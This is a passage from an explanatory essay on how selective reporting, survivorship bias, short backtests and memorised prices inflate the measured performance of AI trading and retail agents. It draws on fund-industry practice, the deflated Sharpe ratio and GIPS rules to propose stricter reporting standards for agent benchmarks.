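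The models may not have had the same number of attempts either. The paper reports three runs per setting, but survival is counted in whole days, so an average of 54.25 days requires at least four runs and an average of 52.40 requires at least five. GPT-5.2's average equals its best result in every setting, as it would if there had been only one run.

In the newer ranking, GPT-5.5's first place is probably safe. Because of its cost, Zhang and colleagues tried it with only one prompting method, so selecting among results helped its rivals more. The four lowest places are much less certain. MiniMax-M2.5 and Qwen3.5 are two days apart, as are GLM-5.1 and Grok-4.3, while Kimi-K2's best run in March was almost 13 days longer than its average.

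Selecting the best runs strengthens the paper's main conclusion, because even the best runs of the best models ended with less than the 30,000 they started with. A best run is also fair evidence that a model can do something at least once, such as keep a store open for 180 days.

### Funds that nobody saw fail

Fund companies can select results in three main ways. In incubation, a company starts several small funds with its own money, waits a year or two, and opens the most successful to the public. Suppose it starts ten funds whose managers have no skill, and the funds' yearly returns differ from the market's by a standard deviation of 15 points. After one year, the best of the ten will beat the market by about 23 points on average, and the company can truthfully advertise that record.

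A company can also close its losing funds or merge them into better ones, leaving only the survivors on its list. Studies of mutual funds estimate that leaving out dead funds raises average returns by 0.1 to 0.9 percentage points a year. At the upper end, this adds about 20% to an investor's apparent wealth over twenty years.

Backfilling happens when a fund joins a database and adds its earlier returns. Managers with poor early years have less reason to join, so the added returns look better than those of funds in general.

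Agent developers can do all of this too. They can test ten versions of an agent's instructions and announce only the best, remove retired models from a leaderboard, or submit an agent to a public ranking only after it has done well in private.

### Correcting for the number of attempts

The deflated Sharpe ratio adjusts a record for the number of strategies that someone tried before choosing it. Bailey and López de Prado (2014), in *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio*, introduced it to correct for selection and for returns that do not follow a bell curve. It first calculates a hurdle, the Sharpe ratio that the best of N attempts would be expected to reach if none had any skill:

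hurdle = √V × [(1 − γ) × z(1 − 1 ÷ N) + γ × z(1 − 1 ÷ (N × e))]

V is the variance of the attempts' Sharpe ratios, γ is about 0.577 and e is about 2.718. The function z(p) gives the point on a standard bell curve that has a share p of the curve below it. The next step compares the measured Sharpe ratio S with the hurdle:

deflated Sharpe ratio = Φ((S − hurdle) × √(T − 1) ÷ √(1 − skewness × S + (kurtosis − 1) ÷ 4 × S²))

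T is the number of returns, and Φ turns the result into a probability. The deflated Sharpe ratio is therefore a probability rather than a ratio, and it is roughly the confidence that the strategy is better than the luckiest of N unskilled strategies.

Suppose an agent has a yearly Sharpe ratio of 2 after 252 trading days, with normal returns:

| Attempts | Hurdle, yearly | Deflated Sharpe ratio |
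|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 98% |
| 10 | 1.6 | 66% |
| 100 | 2.5 | 29% |
| 1,000 | 3.3 | 10% |

The same record is strong evidence of skill after one attempt and weak evidence after a hundred.

*Thinking Fast, Trading Late* (2026) applies the formula to trading strategies that use AI models. With 545 recorded attempts and only 139 test days, the hurdle was 0.26 per day, or about 4.1 per year, and none of the strategies came close. The researchers counted 1,620 attempts for strategies they explored later. Tripling the count raises the hurdle by only about a tenth, so a rough count is much better than none.

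The count has to include the attempts an agent makes on its own. *What survives honest evaluation?* (2026) describes a system in which a language model proposes and refines trading strategies. A ledger automatically records every distinct strategy the system tests, so the count doesn't depend on a researcher's memory.

Attempts that resemble one another should count for less, so *Equity Strategy Backtesting* (2026) uses an estimate of the number of independent attempts. In *VST* (2026), where agents search for trading signals, researchers picked the top 20 of 852 candidate portfolios. All 20 had Sharpe ratios of 1.50 to 1.98 on the data used to develop them, which cleared the hurdle for 852 attempts. The real hurdle was probably lower, because many of the portfolios were alike. But the reported median for the 20 was only 0.71, and the paper warns that even this needs a discount for the size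 of the search.

*Equity Strategy Backtesting* also gives a formula for how much past data a search needs. The minimum backtest length is roughly 2 × ln(N) ÷ R² years, where N is the number of independent attempts and R is the highest yearly Sharpe ratio the best attempt should be expected to reach if none of the strategies has skill. With 100 attempts and an R of 1, this is about nine years.

The deflated Sharpe ratio is less useful for a shop, which has no daily market price. For simulated shops, publishing every run is simpler and more informative.

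### Rules against selective records

The GIPS standards address this problem by limiting what a firm may leave out. The table matches five of CFA Institute's provisions with rules that an evaluator of agents could adopt. These matches are also inferences.

| GIPS provision | Rule for a test of agents |
|---|---|
| A composite must include every portfolio that meets its definition (3.A.5) | Define the agent in advance and publish every run that fits the definition |
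| Ended portfolios stay in the composite's history (3.A.9) | Keep bankrupt runs and retired models in the results |
| A firm must not link actual performance to historical theoretical performance (1.A.27) | Never join simulated returns to live ones |
| A firm must keep the records that support its reports (1.A.25) | Keep the full log of every run |
| A firm should have an outside verifier check it (1.B.3, a recommendation) | Ask an outsider to check that no run is missing |

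The composite rule has a gap that matters more for agents than for funds. Firms must include fee-paying accounts but may leave out others (3.A.4). A fund that a company incubates with its own money can therefore stay out of the record, and so can almost every test run of an agent. The rule for agents should be stricter. A developer can run as many trials as it needs to fix faults, but it should then announce the version and the number of runs, and every run after that should count. The developer could still call a bad result a software fault and start again, so it should also publish the number of abandoned rounds.

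GIPS also excuses firms from publishing the spread of returns within a composite of five or fewer accounts (4.A.1.i). Many agent tests have five runs or fewer, which is when a single run can change the average most. Evaluators have little reason to use this exemption, since they can list five balances in one line.

Under GIPS provision 3.A.9, an ended portfolio's history stops at its last full measurement period, which can leave out a final crash. When scoring agents, a bankrupt run should stay in the results with its final balance. GIPS also requires firms to keep a discontinued composite on their list for at least five years (1.A.22), and the same period would be a reasonable minimum for keeping discontinued models on a leaderboard.

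Joining simulated and actual returns can hide how little real evidence there is. If an agent gained 60% in a replay of last year's prices and 2% in its first three months with real money, the joined record would show a 63% gain over 15 months. Nearly all of that gain would come from a period whose prices the developer already knew. An entirely simulated benchmark has no actual returns to keep separate. The closest equivalent is to separate results under the conditions used to tune the agent from results under conditions it had never encountered, such as a new set of simulated customers.

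Records are less likely to expose omitted results here than in fund management. A client whose account is left out of a composite still has statements that prove it existed, but no one outside the developer's office may know about an omitted test run. Zhang and colleagues did publish RetailBench's code and raw logs. If the logs include the runs that weren't selected, readers can calculate the averages themselves.

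An outside verifier could help detect missing runs by comparing the published runs with the bills for model usage. This works less well when an AI company tests its own model and pays no bill. A GIPS verifier checks a firm's policies and whether the firm follows them, but the standard disclosure states that this does not assure the accuracy of any specific report. A firm can pay for a separate examination of one composite, which is closer to what a buyer of an agent would want.

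### Twenty years instead of six months

An evaluator who tests agents on past prices has to choose the dates and the stocks, and both choices can favour an agent even if the evaluator publishes every run. *Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?* (Li, Kim and colleagues, 2026) lists earlier studies of trading programs built on language models. One covered three stocks for three months, and others covered five or six stocks for six months.

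Li and colleagues first repeated an earlier test of two programs, FinMem and FinAgent, on Tesla, Netflix, Amazon and Microsoft from October 2022 to April 2023. FinMem gained 19.9% on Tesla with one model and 5.3% with another, compared with the 61.8% its developers had reported. Both results beat holding Tesla stock, which lost 20.5%, but neither program was consistently best across the four stocks.

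The extended test covered as much as two decades, ending in January 2024. The programs clearly earned more than the alternatives on only one of the four stocks, Tesla. On Netflix, buying and holding returned 23.9% a year, compared with 16.8% for FinAgent and 12.6% for FinMem.

The choice of the four stocks also favoured good results, because they are famous today for having done well. Li and colleagues therefore built a test framework called FINSABER, which uses the companies that were in the S&P 500 at the time, including those that later left the stock market. It picks new stocks for each period by fixed methods, such as random choice or recent price gains. Each method covered between 63 and 91 stocks in total. The table gives average yearly returns, with Sharpe ratios in brackets.

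| | Random stocks | Recent winners |
|---|---|---|
| Buy and hold | 6.7% (0.32) | 9.9% (0.38) |
| FinMem | −0.1% (−0.25) | 3.6% (0.03) |
| FinAgent | 4.5% (0.09) | 14.0% (0.10) |

FinAgent earned the highest return on recent winners, but its Sharpe ratio was much lower than that of buying and holding. Neither program had a statistically significant alpha. The earlier advantages had largely disappeared.

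The result covers two programs running on models from the GPT-4o generation, each trading one stock at a time, so it doesn't show how agents from late 2026 would perform. It is still good evidence that six months and a few stocks are not enough to establish an advantage.

Evaluators can also choose the wrong past days to hold back for testing. According to EconoTimes' *Random Validation Days Inflated AI Trading Scores, Everesteer Tests Show*, the company Everesteer asked agents to rank futures contracts by their returns over the next 20 days. When the test days were chosen at random, scores were more than 0.2 higher than on private data in 26 of 28 runs. The 20-day periods that follow two neighbouring days overlap by 19 days, so an agent that learns from one has seen most of the answer for the other. When the test days came later than the training days, the median score over 115 runs was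 0.009 below the private one.

### Models that remember the prices

A language model's training data may cover the months on which an evaluator tests it. Li and colleagues could not rule this out. They point out that such data would have helped the programs, which makes their poor results more convincing. The same doubt would undermine a good result.

Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *From Knowing to Doing*, tried to remove the memories by hiding what triggers them. Their agents trade stocks in the CSI 300, an index of 300 large Chinese companies, and see only prices, trading volumes and figures calculated from them. Software replaces each company's code with an alias and each date with a day number, in the instructions and in everything the agent's tools return. The aliases change between runs.

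Zhu and colleagues tested the disguise by giving ten models 200 disguised samples and asking them to identify the stock and the date. The best model had the right stock among its five guesses 10.2% of the time. No model got both the stock and the approximate date right in more than 1.5% of cases.

They tested the effect on trading with one model, Step-3.5-Flash, mostly in periods of about 43 trading days. These are its median returns:

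| What the agent could see | Real names and dates | Hidden names and dates |
|---|---|---|
| Stock codes only | −0.16% | 0.00% |
| A prepared table of figures | −3.61% | −3.76% |
| Research tools | −2.11% | −1.83% |

When given only stock codes, the agent bought shares if it recognised the codes and kept its cash if it didn't. Its explanations described Kweichow Moutai as a "liquor leader" when it was given real names, which it could not have learned from prices, but discussed recent returns and volatility when it was given aliases. Returns hardly changed, so in this test memory affected the model's reasoning more than its profits. The test used a single model that lost money either way, so it can't show how much memory would help a stronger one.

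Zhu and colleagues then ran ten models, including Step-3.5-Flash, with everything hidden, over 548 trading days from January 2024 to April 2026. They published the median of several runs instead of the best. Five models beat the index's 36.9% gain, led by Qwen3.6-Plus with 85.3%. After removing the effects of the market and common investing styles, only Claude Opus 4.7 had a stock-picking result above zero, at 0.2%.

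Hiding names works best when the agent sees only numbers. A news story about a new phone or a change of chief executive could identify the company even without its name, so agents that read the news are harder to test this way. Hiding names also doesn't stop an agent from using general knowledge it remembers, such as which kinds of shares did well in 2024.

### Waiting for prices that do not exist yet

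Evaluators can keep a model from relying on recall by testing it only on dates after its training data ends. But Zhu and colleagues point out that this period shrinks with every new release, and that models with different training dates can't share the same test.

A live test removes the problem because agents can't have memorized future prices. HKU Business School's *Who Is the Best AI FX Trader?* describes one in which agents from ten model families, including GPT, Claude and DeepSeek, trade in live foreign exchange markets under identical conditions. A live test also prevents anyone from choosing a past period that makes the results look good.

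Live tests take a long time. Zhu and colleagues estimate that running one model three times through their 548 trading days takes between 6 and 72 hours. A live test of the same length would take more than two years, and the owner would probably have replaced the model long before it ended. Luck has more influence on the result of a shorter live test.

Evaluators can still choose which live results to report. A company could open twenty live accounts, wait six months, and advertise the best, as fund companies do with incubated funds. It could avoid suspicion of doing this by publishing a list of all its accounts, with their start and planned end dates, before the first trade.
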